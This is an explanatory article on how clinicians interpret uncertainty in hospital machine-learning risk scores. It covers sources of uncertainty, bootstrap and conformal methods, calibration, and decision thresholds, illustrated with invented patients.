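# How hospital clinicians interpret and act on uncertainty in machine-learning risk scores

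## What a hospital risk score is and what its display shows

A hospital risk score is a model's estimate of the chance that a patient will have a given event, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death, within a stated time. An early warning score is a risk score for deterioration in hospital. Computers now recalculate these scores as new data arrive, but nurses worked out the first ones by hand. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart that Morgan and colleagues introduced in 1997. The chart turned five vital signs (systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen) into points for a nurse to add up.

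Points scores like this are still widely used. The National Early Warning Score counts 0 to 4 points as low risk, 5 or 6 as medium and 7 or more as high. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* gives 7 as the threshold for calling the rapid response team, which comes to deteriorating patients on the ward. The successor score, NEWS2, is standard across the National Health Service in England. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes. Machine-learning scores can include all of these and more, but they are a minority. Rostam Niakan Kalhori and colleagues reviewed 43 electronic systems, of which 11 used a predictive algorithm.

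### One patient, scored every hour

Imagine a 71-year-old woman on her second day on a medical ward with pneumonia. Her risk score is 4% at 1 p.m. and 5% at 2 p.m. Shortly before 3 p.m., a nurse records a faster breathing rate, and a lab result comes back worse than that morning's. Her 3 p.m. score is 9%.

The woman and her numbers are invented, but the system that would produce them is real. Kaiser Permanente runs it in 21 hospitals in northern California under the name Advance Alert Monitor, and *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, the system runs a logistic regression, a formula that weighs measurements and returns a probability. The inputs are the patient's laboratory tests, vital signs, neurological status and resuscitation instructions, indexes of how ill she is and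 what chronic conditions she has, and facts such as how long she has been in hospital. The team fitted the formula to 649,418 earlier hospital stays, and the patient deteriorated in 19,153 of them.

The 9% is her chance of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or of death on the ward, in the next 12 hours. This 12-hour window is the prediction horizon. The number means little without it, since a 9% risk over 12 hours calls for a very different response from a 9% risk over a month.

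The system raises an alert when a patient's predicted risk reaches 8%, which the record software shows as a score of 5 on its own scale. At this threshold, the hospital gets one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The sensitivity is 49%, so about half of deteriorations come with no alert beforehand. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorations but interrupt staff more often.

An alert threshold is a software setting, whereas a decision threshold is the risk above which acting should do more good than not acting. The decision threshold depends on the action. Repeating a set of vital signs takes a few minutes, so a small risk justifies it, but it takes a larger risk to justify a bed in intensive care. For this reason, the points score that two Australian hospitals use, described in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, has several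 steps. It runs from 0 to 8 or more, and as it rises, the prescribed response goes from more frequent observations to an immediate call to the medical emergency team.

Other hospitals have picked a single cutoff on statistical grounds. Stanford Hospital uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 built by the record-software company Epic. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the hospital set its alert at 65 because a validation study found that this cutoff best balanced precision (the share of alerts followed by an event) and recall (the share of events preceded by an alert). Both were 20%, so a nurse who read a score of 65 as a 65% risk would overestimate the risk about threefold.

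A clinician can take a percentage at face value when the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 12% of the patients given a 12% risk go on to have the event. A model can be poorly calibrated when it is used on new patients. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a breast cancer model tested on new data. Among women given a 20% risk of recurrence, the actual risk was somewhere between about 25% and 45%. A model can also be well calibrated for the whole hospital but not for 71-year-olds with pneumonia, so Riley and colleagues want developers to check calibration in subgroups as well.

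### Who sees the score

Kaiser keeps the scores off ward staff's screens to limit alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alarms when there are too many. A specially trained nurse working remotely gets the alert, reviews the chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital, who makes a structured assessment and then contacts the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may mean moving the patient to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The physician therefore receives mostly a colleague's judgement rather than the score itself. Earlier, at Kaiser's two pilot hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours.

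Stanford sends its alert to the patient's nurse and physician at the same time, with instructions to meet for a short structured discussion and work through a checklist. The index behind the alert updates every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. According to the study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the nurse spends most of the day on one unit with a computer on wheels. The physician belongs to a team with about 12 patients, moves between several units and reads the record on a mobile device. When an alert arrives, the nurse has probably just seen the patient, but the physician may not have done so since morning.

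A third design displays the score on the patient list that both nurses and prescribers see when they log in. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports on one example, the CONCERN early warning score, which was tested in two American health systems. CONCERN predicts deterioration over the next 24 hours and appears as a green, yellow or red icon. It updates hourly and does not interrupt anyone. No icon appears during a patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

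CONCERN is unusual in working from nursing records, on the theory that nurses check and write more when a patient worries them. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) lists the five groups of factors behind the colour: the content of nursing notes, how often nurses write them, how often they take vital signs, how often they comment on those vital signs, and the giving of medication. Clicking on the icon shows these factors with their relative weight for that patient, the entries in the record that contributed, a line showing the score's trend (its direction and speed of change) since admission, and where the patient's score falls among all scores. This is much more than most displays offer, but it does not include a range around the estimate.

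### What a probability expresses, and what a range adds

Suppose the 71-year-old's 9% is exactly right. Of 100 patients like her, 9 will deteriorate within 12 hours, but nobody can say whether she will be one of them. This is outcome uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, and the 9% already accounts for it fully. Riley and colleagues give the example of a patient whose five-year risk of death is 0.3. The doctor can say that 30 in 100 similar people will die within five years, but not whether this patient will be one of them.

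The 9% may also be wrong. The model was fitted to data from a limited number of patients, perhaps few of them like her, and a different sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different formula and a different figure. A range around the estimate expresses this model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. Statisticians can calculate the range in several ways, such as refitting the model many times on resampled data. Riley and colleagues give an example from CRASH, an online calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Everything in that interval counts as high risk. If the interval had run from 8% to 89%, they note, a clinician might doubt whether the model was precise enough to inform a decision about that patient.

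Uncertainty about a risk estimate is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the outcome. A range of 2% to 30% around our patient's 9% would describe how far off the 9% could be, not how badly her afternoon might go, because the event either happens or it does not. A narrow range does not make the outcome more certain. If the risk is 50% with a range of 49% to 51%, the estimate is very precise, but the event is about as likely to happen as not. More data from similar patients would narrow the range, but the outcome would remain just as uncertain.

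Terms for uncertainty are not settled, which makes this literature somewhat harder to read. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) uses "epistemic" for uncertainty about whether a particular patient has the disease, and "artefactual" for uncertainty that comes from the dataset and the modelling choices.

Opinions also differ on whether a display should show the range. Riley and colleagues recommend showing it, even where a single figure guides the decision. They acknowledge the opposing view that one probability is hard enough to explain and that adding a range is often a needless complication. They do not want doctors to pass the range on to every patient by default.

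### What deployed tools show

Few tools show a range. Gray and colleagues at the University of Liverpool screened 3,359 papers and found 130 tools that had learned from data and were in clinical use, validated in clinical use or open to the public. They left out scores that a person could reasonably work out by hand.

Ninety of the 130 tools gave some quantified uncertainty. Of these, 68 gave only a probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". Six used natural frequencies, such as 10 out of 100. Another six gave intervals, four around a probability (about 3% of all the tools) and two around a score. Some of the other 40 may also have shown uncertainty, since some of the papers did not make clear what the user saw.

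Even a probability on its own can be ambiguous. Gray and colleagues tried a public calculator for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep, and got "30.9% - low risk". That could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that episodes take up 31% of the time asleep. A hospital score avoids this problem if its display states the predicted event and the time period, but it may not if the display shows only a number from 0 to 100.

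Many tools also sort patients into levels, and 51 of the 130 did so by risk. Only 35 papers on tools that sort patients explained their rule, and Gray and colleagues judged the cutoffs arbitrary in 17 of these. One tool labelled everything below 50% low risk, a rule that would put nearly everyone on our patient's ward in that group. Colours also have no fixed meaning across tools. Green stands for low risk in one surgical calculator, while a greener display in another tool means a smaller error in the prediction. A clinician who used both could misread a confident prediction of harm as low risk.

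Only one of the 130 tools had an explicit statement of uncertainty that its developers tested for its effect on decisions. The tool, from sleep medicine, could return "unsure" instead of an answer. The developers tested whether the "unsure" results reduced the number of missed cases, but the test did not measure what clinicians did when they saw that result.

These figures need care when applied to early warning scores, because the review covers all of medicine, from cancer to obstetrics, and many of its tools are calculators that a doctor fills in once. Gray and colleagues put only seven tools under monitoring and management, including a sepsis warning system and tools for seizures and emergency visits. Their search covered only papers published before 31 March 2024. The review is still a preprint, and no newer count seems to have appeared. Rostam Niakan Kalhori and colleagues reviewed early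 warning systems specifically, up to December 2025, but their eight research questions concern automation, algorithms, technology, settings, inputs, purposes and results, not how a system displays uncertainty.

*Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction* describes RUNE, a calculator for the risk of death in emergency abdominal surgery. RUNE was built from data on 127,134 operations and shows the whole spread of plausible risks for a patient. A surgical team can consult it once, before an operation, but on the ward a new estimate arrives every hour, or every 15 minutes. *CURE-AI*, a framework for designing risk displays, criticises probabilities, intervals and error bars for staying fixed while the patient's record changes.

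The nurse who sees the 9% at three o'clock therefore can't tell from the number alone whether it is reliable, whether it is changing, or what to do. One physician whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed about CONCERN described looking at what had gone into a changed score and asking, "do we trust this?" A display of only the current figure shows the same 9% for a patient who was at 4% two hours ago and one who has been at 9% since yesterday, though their situations differ. The nurse also has to decide whether to call the physician now, repeat the vital signs, or wait for the four o'clock score.

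## Where uncertainty in a patient's score comes from and how it is calculated

A risk score can be uncertain for five reasons, and several usually apply at once. Nobody knows how the patient's illness will turn out. The developers had records of a limited number of past patients (the training data). They also made choices that another team would have made differently. Some of the patient's measurements may be missing or hours old. The patient may also be unlike anyone in the training data. It matters which reasons apply, because another blood test can resolve only some kinds of uncertainty.

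### What makes a score uncertain

Outcome uncertainty is usually large. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Pate and colleagues used the records of 40,830 patients to fit a model predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its eight predictors, which included age and blood pressure, explained only about 21% of the variation in who died.

This uncertainty, which textbooks call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed list of predictors. Adding a scan result to the model, for example, would place each patient in a narrower group with a higher or lower risk. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that for this reason a patient has no single true risk. A score estimates how often the event happens among people with the same predictor values, and everyone belongs to many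 such groups. The 71-year-old with the 9% score has one risk as a woman with pneumonia and another as a woman with pneumonia and kidney disease.

The uncertainty caused by limited training data depends on the number of events as well as the number of patients. For the heart-attack model, the minimum was about 7 deaths per predictor, and the full records had 356 per predictor. Kaiser Permanente's hourly system, developed using 19,153 deteriorations, also appears to have enough data. But even a large dataset may contain few people with an unusual combination of characteristics, and Riley and colleagues point out in their 2025 article that risk estimates for such people are less certain. Testing the patient again does not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from a lack of data on similar patients.

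Developers also have to make choices such as which predictors to include, what type of model to use and how to treat missing values. A 2019 analysis of heart-disease risk in English general practice, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, varied several of these choices, including whether the model allowed for changes in heart-disease rates over time. Individual patients' predicted risks varied considerably between models, but the usual performance measures did not reveal this, and more tests on the patient would not have settled which model was right. Depending on the model, 3.8 million people in England could be misclassified as needing a statin.

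Sparse data is the source of uncertainty that ward staff can reduce the same day, by taking new measurements. A score may be updated every hour while a nurse takes vital signs every few hours and the laboratory reports once a day, so the 3 p.m. score can rely on a blood test from breakfast time. When a value is missing altogether, the software has to estimate it (imputation) or use a model that can run without it.

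A patient may also come from a different population than the training data. Hospitals differ in which patients they admit and how they measure and treat them, and all of this changes over time. A model fitted to general medical patients will return a percentage for a pregnant woman even if its training data included no pregnancies. Further tests on her give the model more inputs, but the training data still include no comparable patients from which to estimate how those results relate to her risk.

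### Two patients with a score of 12%

Suppose a man on the ward has signs of infection, and nobody has measured his lactate. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a raised level is a warning sign in sepsis. Judging by his other results, there is a 75% chance that his lactate is normal, in which case his risk of deteriorating is 8%. There is a 25% chance that it is raised, in which case his risk is 24%. The display shows the average of the two risks, weighted by these chances:

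0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 24% = 12%

A second invented patient has no missing measurements. The hospital's developers have built five models that perform equally well overall, and the models give this patient scores of 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%. The average is again 12%, so the two patients look identical on a screen that shows only one number.

Measuring the man's lactate would change his score from 12% to either 8% or 24%. Repeating the second patient's tests would not make the five models agree, because none of their inputs is missing. To resolve the disagreement, the developers would need more training data or evidence that one of the models is better for patients like this one.

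The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, is 6.9 percentage points across the two possible lactate results and 2.8 points across the five models. The missing test therefore adds much more uncertainty to the first score than the choice of model adds to the second.

Even so, the lactate result would on average remove only about 5% of the uncertainty about the man's outcome. The variance of a yes-or-no event measures how unpredictable it is and equals p(1 − p), where p is the risk. Before the test, the variance is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. After the test, it is 0.074 if the lactate is normal and 0.182 if it is raised, which averages about 0.101 when weighted by how likely each result is. The test can still double his score, and whether it is worth ordering depends on where the decision threshold lies.

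### Refitting on resampled data

Bootstrapping estimates how much a score depends on the particular patients in the training data. Riley, Pate and colleagues set out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. From the training data of *n* patients, draw *n* at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear more than once, and more than a third will not appear at all.
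2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating the original development process as exactly as possible, including any selection of predictors.
3. Score the patient with the new model.
4. Do this at least 200 times. For a 95% range, leave out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores.

When they applied this to the full heart-attack data, a patient with an original risk of 20% got scores from 15% to 25%. When they repeated it with a random 500 of the patients, of whom 35 had died, a patient at 20% got scores from about 0% to 80%. Yet the model built from those 500 patients had looked slightly better than the full-data model on the standard measure of performance, the c-statistic (0.82 versus 0.80). The c-statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives.

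Every refit repeats the original modelling procedure, so the bootstrap range leaves out uncertainty about the choices made in that procedure. The calculation also assumes that the patient's inputs are correct and that the training data represent the hospital where the model now runs. If the model is miscalibrated there, the range may be narrow but centred on the wrong figure. Riley and colleagues stress in the 2025 article that developers have to get calibration right before a range is of any use. They also note that most published models come as a single formula or calculator, while a hospital that wants bootstrap ranges for new patients needs more, such as all the refitted models.

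A Bayesian model produces a range by treating the weights in its formula as uncertain from the start and calculating a distribution of risks for each patient. This distribution reflects only the uncertainty that the developers included in the model.

### Training several models

An ensemble is a set of models that all score the same patient. The average of their scores is the risk score, and the spread is a measure of model uncertainty. A simple way to turn the spread into a range is to take one standard deviation either side of the average. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) did this with the decision trees in a random forest, as a baseline for a better method. For the second patient above, it gives a range of about 9% to 15%, which leaves out the scores from two of the five models. The method doesn't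 guarantee how often such a range will be right.

The spread covers different sources of uncertainty depending on how the models differ. Developers can train the models on different bootstrap samples, use different kinds of model, or retrain the same neural network from a new random starting point. Retraining is convenient because a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data are random anyway. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) measures how much variation this randomness produces by itself.

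One study trained each of several models 100 times, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, a two-layer neural network trained on a fresh sample of 500 patients each time gave scores with a 95% range 49 points wide. When the 500 patients stayed the same and only the random starting point changed, the range was 14 points wide. With 5,000 patients, the range was 15 points for fresh samples and 9 points when only the starting point changed. A logistic regression fitted by a standard method had a range of 26 points on fresh samples of 500 patients and 8 points on fresh samples of 5,000. Its scores did not vary on fixed data, because it always arrives at the same formula.

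In Miller and Blume's figures, random starts have a smaller effect than new data, a little over a quarter as large with 500 patients and about 60% as large with 5,000, although they describe the two effects as comparable. An ensemble that varies only the random start will therefore understate model uncertainty. The random start still matters for patients near a cutoff. When a patient's true risk is just above the cutoff, two copies of the two-layer network trained on 5,000 patients put that patient on opposite sides about 11% of the time.

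An ensemble can also give a narrow range for a patient whom none of its models can score properly. If all five models were trained on the same records, and those records contain no pregnant women, their scores for a pregnant woman may be close together and all wrong.

### Sampling the missing values

Monte Carlo imputation deals with data sparsity by filling in a missing measurement many times. The software first estimates how likely each possible value is, given the patient's other results. It then draws a value at random according to those likelihoods, runs the risk model, and repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times. For the man with no lactate result, about 750 runs would return 8% and about 250 would return 24%. Lactate levels vary continuously, so a real system would produce a spread of scores clustered around those two figures.

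A range can misrepresent such a result. A bar from 8% to 24% would suggest that 16% is a likely value for the man's risk, but in this example 16% is impossible.

Filling in a missing value only once hides the uncertainty it causes. If the software inserts the most likely value, a normal lactate, the display shows 8% and doesn't indicate that the score could be three times as high. Old results cause a similar problem. The software can treat the morning's lactate as current, or it can sample possible current values around it, spreading them more widely as the result ages.

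The method relies on a good estimate of the 75% and the 25%. That estimate comes from patients who had a lactate test, and doctors tend to order one when they are worried. A patient whose doctor saw no need for the test may be less likely to have a raised level than his other results suggest. Barreñada and colleagues note that hospitals, and even individual physicians, differ in when they decide to take a measurement, so an estimate from one hospital may not suit another.

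Monte Carlo imputation also uses a single risk model, so it leaves out model uncertainty. To include both kinds of uncertainty, the software can run every model in an ensemble on every sampled value. The variation within each model's results then comes from the missing lactate, and the differences between the models' averages come from model uncertainty. If a display merges them into one range, the user can't tell whether a lactate test would narrow it.

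The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score gives points for the failure of six organ systems, normally using the worst values from the past 24 hours. Several of these values come from blood tests, so the score lags behind the patient's condition. In *Real-time estimated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score with intervals*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) used data from 5,351 patients in the cardiothoracic intensive care unit of Singapore's National University Hospital. They trained models to predict the delayed measurements, calculated the score in real time from these predictions, and put an interval around it.

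The approach used by He and colleagues predicted death within 24 hours somewhat better than the ordinary SOFA score, with an area under the curve (c-statistic) of 0.870 against 0.843. They suggest that the intervals could prompt staff to order a laboratory test when it is needed, which might catch deterioration earlier and avoid unnecessary tests. The intervals are for a points score for organ failure, though, not a percentage risk. Better prediction of death also does not show that the intervals are the right width. Checking the width would require comparing the intervals with patients' actual SOFA scores, calculated once their blood results came back.

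### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction starts from the errors that a finished model makes. It works with any kind of model and comes with a guarantee about how often it will be right. For a hospital that wants to be right at least 95% of the time, a simple version has four steps:

1. Set aside some patients whose outcomes are known and whose records played no part in fitting the model.
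2. For each of them, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with a score of 12% gets 0.88 if she deteriorated and 0.12 if she did not.
3. Find the cutoff that 95% of these values do not exceed.
4. For a new patient, do the same calculation for each possible outcome, and keep the outcomes whose values are no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85. For a patient with a score of 12%, deterioration has a value of 0.88, so the method drops it and predicts that the patient will stay stable. For a patient with a score of 24%, deterioration has a value of 0.76 and stability 0.24. The method keeps both outcomes, so it cannot determine which will happen. Some systems give no prediction in such cases.

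The method guarantees that the outcomes it keeps will include the real one for at least 95% of new patients. This guarantee holds only if the new patients are exchangeable with those set aside in the first step, meaning that they could all have come from the same pool in any order. A hospital breaks this condition if it opens a transplant unit or changes how it treats sepsis.

The 95% is also an average over patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Coverage can be 98% among 900 ordinary patients and only 68% among 100 patients with rare conditions, and still average 95%. The average is even less informative when the event is uncommon. In the records behind Kaiser's system, the patient deteriorated in about 3% of hospital stays. A method that always predicted "no deterioration" would have been right for about 97% of those stays, exceeding 95%, but would have missed every patient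 who deteriorated.

The guarantee that Ugwu and colleagues state for their conformal intervals is about the outcome, which they code as 0.75 on a day with an infection and 0.25 on a day without. It does not cover the patient's true risk, which may lie outside the interval. A nurse could easily take the interval as a range for the chance of infection, because it is drawn on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

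Because the method works from the model's actual errors, it accounts for every source of uncertainty that also affected the patients set aside, but it does not separate these sources. A patient for whom both outcomes remain possible may be missing a lactate result, or may have complete data and a risk high enough to make either outcome plausible.

### Measuring how unusual the patient is

None of these methods reliably flags a patient unlike those in the training data. A more direct approach is to measure the distance between the new patient and past ones. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on 100 patients. The model uses two features of a CT scan to sort tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, into high and low risk.

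Their uncertainty score is *d* × (*d*/*a*), where *d* is the distance from the new patient to the nearest training patient in the predicted class and *a* is the distance to the nearest one in the other class. A patient with *d* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.4 scores 0.1. The formula can give a low score to a patient who is far from every training patient. With *d* = 2 and *a* = 20, the nearest match is ten times further away than in the first example, but the score only doubles to 0.2 because the nearest patient in the other class is fifty times further away. Van Daalen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such outliers and say that a better one would account for how empty the surrounding region is. This would be harder for an early warning score with dozens of inputs, because patients are spread more thinly as the number of measurements grows.

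### How far one patient's score moves between models

Barreñada and colleagues ran the broadest test of how these sources compare. They used data on women with ovarian tumours to estimate each woman's risk that the tumour was cancerous. They built the model in 594 ways by combining 33 modelling approaches, six ways of defining measurements or handling missing ones, and three sources of training data (hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö). They trained each version on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. To study large samples, they generated synthetic patients from the real records.

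The table compares the variation from resampling alone, using one preferred modelling approach, with the variation across all 59,400 models. The last two columns show the share of models, averaged across patients, that placed a patient on the opposite side of a 10% threshold for recommending surgery from most models.

| Patients in training sample | Average 95% range, resampling only | Average 95% range, all models | Minority recommendation, resampling only | Minority recommendation, all models |
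|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, a bootstrap range would have looked reassuringly narrow, at 4 points on average, but scores from other defensible models, or from models trained at another hospital, would have varied over a range about ten times as wide. More training data almost eliminated the variation from resampling but barely reduced the variation from the choice of model or hospital.

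The 39-point range is probably wider than clinicians would see on a ward. Some of the spread comes from weaker models, as areas under the curve ran from 0.83 to 0.98 even at the largest sample size. More than a third of the tumours were malignant, and ranges are narrower when the event is rare, as deterioration on a ward is. But Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors in every model, and varying them would have widened the range.

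In one smaller study, it is easier to tell the good models from the poor ones. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 6,087 patients with suspicious symptoms. The areas under the curve were all between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, the neural network gave a risk of 37%, logistic regression 36%, and the random forest 3%. But the random forest was poorly calibrated, so its developers would have had reason to distrust it.

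Even a small difference between models can matter for a patient near the 2% threshold that doctors use for this diagnosis. Three models that shared the best area under the curve, 0.84, gave one such patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, so two put the patient below the threshold and one above it. This comparison excludes variation from imputation, because Yusufujiang and colleagues chose to fill in missing values only once to avoid adding it.

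*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) uses records of 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients from five American centres. On average, the risk predicted by a neural network trained once in the usual way was 9.2 points from the median prediction of networks trained on bootstrap samples. Training the network with a penalty for straying from those networks' predictions reduced the gap to 7.1 points, with no substantive change in how well it separated patients by outcome. Averaging 200 networks reduced the gap further. But the averaged networks weigh the predictors differently, which makes it harder to explain to a doctor why a patient's score is high.

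### Why good calibration is not enough

A model can be well calibrated and still be of little use for judging any one patient's risk. If a hospital assigned every admitted patient a risk score of 3%, and 3% of them deteriorated, the scores would be perfectly calibrated across the hospital, even though a young man with a broken wrist and an old man in septic shock would have the same score.

The missing lactate shows how this happens with a sensible model. Among 100 men with the same results as the first patient and no lactate measurement, 75 have a normal level, and 8% of those (6 men) deteriorate. The other 25 have a raised level, and 24% of those (also 6 men) deteriorate. In total, 12 of the 100 deteriorate, which matches the displayed score of 12%, but with a lactate result each man would have scored either 8% or 24%.

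Two models that perform equally well overall can also give the same patient different scores. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* compares QRISK3, a standard calculator for heart disease and stroke risk, with a model that allowed for differences between sites. It uses data on 3.6 million patients at 392 sites in a British primary care database. The sites differed widely in how often patients had these illnesses and how much staff recorded about them. The two models were equally well calibrated and equally good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. Yet among patients to whom QRISK3 gave a 10% risk, 95% of the other model's predictions fell between 7.2% and 13.7%.

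Poor calibration is still a useful warning that individual predictions may be unstable. Riley and Collins (2023) found in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* that unstable individual predictions often lead to miscalibration when the model is applied to new data. Good calibration does not show that individual predictions are stable, because a calibration test groups patients by predicted risk and counts events in each group, so errors for different patients can cancel out. A range around a calibration curve has the same limitation. In Riley and colleagues' breast cancer example, the range for a predicted risk of 80% runs from 78% to 100%, and it describes everyone who gets that prediction, whatever their age or other characteristics.

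Researchers disagree about how much hospitals should worry when equally useful models give the same patient different scores. Barreñada and colleagues hold that a model is worth using if it improves results across the whole patient population, even if an equally useful model would recommend treatment for a patient whom the first model would leave untreated. Riley, Pate and colleagues agree that a model with unstable scores can do good overall, but they want developers to aim for stable scores for each patient because most consultations are about helping one person. They concede that accurate calibration in ever smaller groups of patients may be impossible without enormous amounts of training data.

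## When uncertainty should change the decision

Uncertainty about a patient's risk can matter a great deal when the clinician can take another measurement before deciding, because the range of possible risks shows whether the result might change the plan. If the clinician must either act now or do nothing, the average risk is enough to decide, however wide the range around it.

### The threshold rule

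Suppose that an action, such as calling the rapid response team, brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise deteriorate and a harm H to a patient who would not. The harm includes side effects and the staff time lost to other patients. If the patient's risk is p, acting is better than not acting when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The decision threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal, p = H / (H + B). With a benefit (B) of 9 and a harm (H) of 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

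Anyone who sets a threshold is therefore weighing benefit against harm. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, imagine a guideline group that wants aggressive treatment for heart-attack patients whose 30-day risk of death is above 2%. At exactly 2%, the benefit to 2 patients in 100 has to balance the harm to the other 98, so the group must think that treating one patient who would have died is worth treating 49 who would have lived. By the same reasoning, Kaiser Permanente's alert cutoff of 8% implies that one useful alert is worth 11.5 needless ones.

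Developers often choose cutoffs by other means. Besides the tools with arbitrary cutoffs, Gray and colleagues found 11 whose developers chose the cutoff that optimised a statistic, such as a combination of sensitivity and specificity. Most such statistics don't account for how bad a missed deterioration is compared with a needless call.

A risk score also does not measure B, the benefit of acting. A patient with advanced cancer may have a high risk of death that intensive care would barely lower. The benefit of transferring that patient to intensive care is then small, so the threshold for transfer is high, whatever the score.

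### Acting now or not at all

The expected gain from acting is p × B − (1 − p) × H, or p × (B + H) − H, where p is the risk, B is the benefit and H is the harm of one needless action. If B is 9 and H is 1, the gain is 10p − 1. Because the gain is linear in p, the average gain across several risks equals the gain at the average risk.

Take again the man with no lactate result, who has a 75% chance of an 8% risk and a 25% chance of a 24% risk. Acting is worth −0.2 if his lactate is normal and 1.4 if it is raised, which averages out at:

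0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.20

His average risk of 12% gives the same answer, since 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.20. Averaging the gains for the patient whom five models scored at 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% also gives 0.20. A clinician who has to choose immediately should act for both patients.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses the example of nuclear power plant failures to argue that anyone who has to decide without further information should use the mean of the possible probabilities, not the median. The man's median risk is 8%, because his lactate is probably normal. A clinician who relied on that figure would not intervene and would give up an expected gain of 0.20.

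The rule already compares holding off with acting, so a range that crosses the threshold is not by itself a reason to hold off.

This result depends on judging options by their average outcome, but some people also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) show in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion makes a decision maker more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, and less inclined when the treatment's effects are ambiguous. On this account, a vague risk score is a reason to act slightly sooner. Howard's argument from logical consistency rules out that adjustment. A hospital that is especially worried about missed deteriorations can instead give B a higher value, which lowers the threshold for every patient and lets others inspect the reason.

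### What the lactate test is worth

Now suppose the clinician can measure the man's lactate before deciding. The table shows what would happen to 100 men like him under three policies.

| Policy | Men who would deteriorate and get the action | Men who get it needlessly | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act for everybody now | 12 | 88 | 12 × 9 − 88 = 20 |
| Measure lactate, act only if raised | 6 | 19 | 6 × 9 − 19 = 35 |

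At these values, measuring lactate first is worth 0.35 per man, compared with 0.20 for acting now. It spares 69 men a needless action but misses 6 who deteriorate despite a normal lactate. The test therefore adds 0.15 per man, before subtracting its cost and the harm of any delay.

Waiting for the lactate result can make testing first the worse choice. Starting treatment an hour later may make it less effective for the 6 men with a raised lactate who need it. If the wait cut their benefit from 9 to below 6.5, treating everyone immediately would be better, even if the test were free. If the first dose does little harm, a clinician may also be able to avoid the delay by starting treatment immediately and stopping it if the lactate comes back normal.

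The lactate test is useful here because its two possible results put the risk at 8% or 24%, on either side of the 10% threshold. With a benefit of 19, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the clinician should act whatever the result. The same range can matter for one action and not for another. If repeating the man's vital signs is justified at a risk of 2% and an intensive care bed at 30%, the lactate result affects neither choice, but it still affects whether to call the rapid response team, which is justified at 10%.

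Finding out which model is right would be worth much less for the patient with five conflicting models. If each model is equally likely to be right, acting only when the correct model's risk estimate exceeds 10% is worth 0.24 on average, 0.04 more than acting now.

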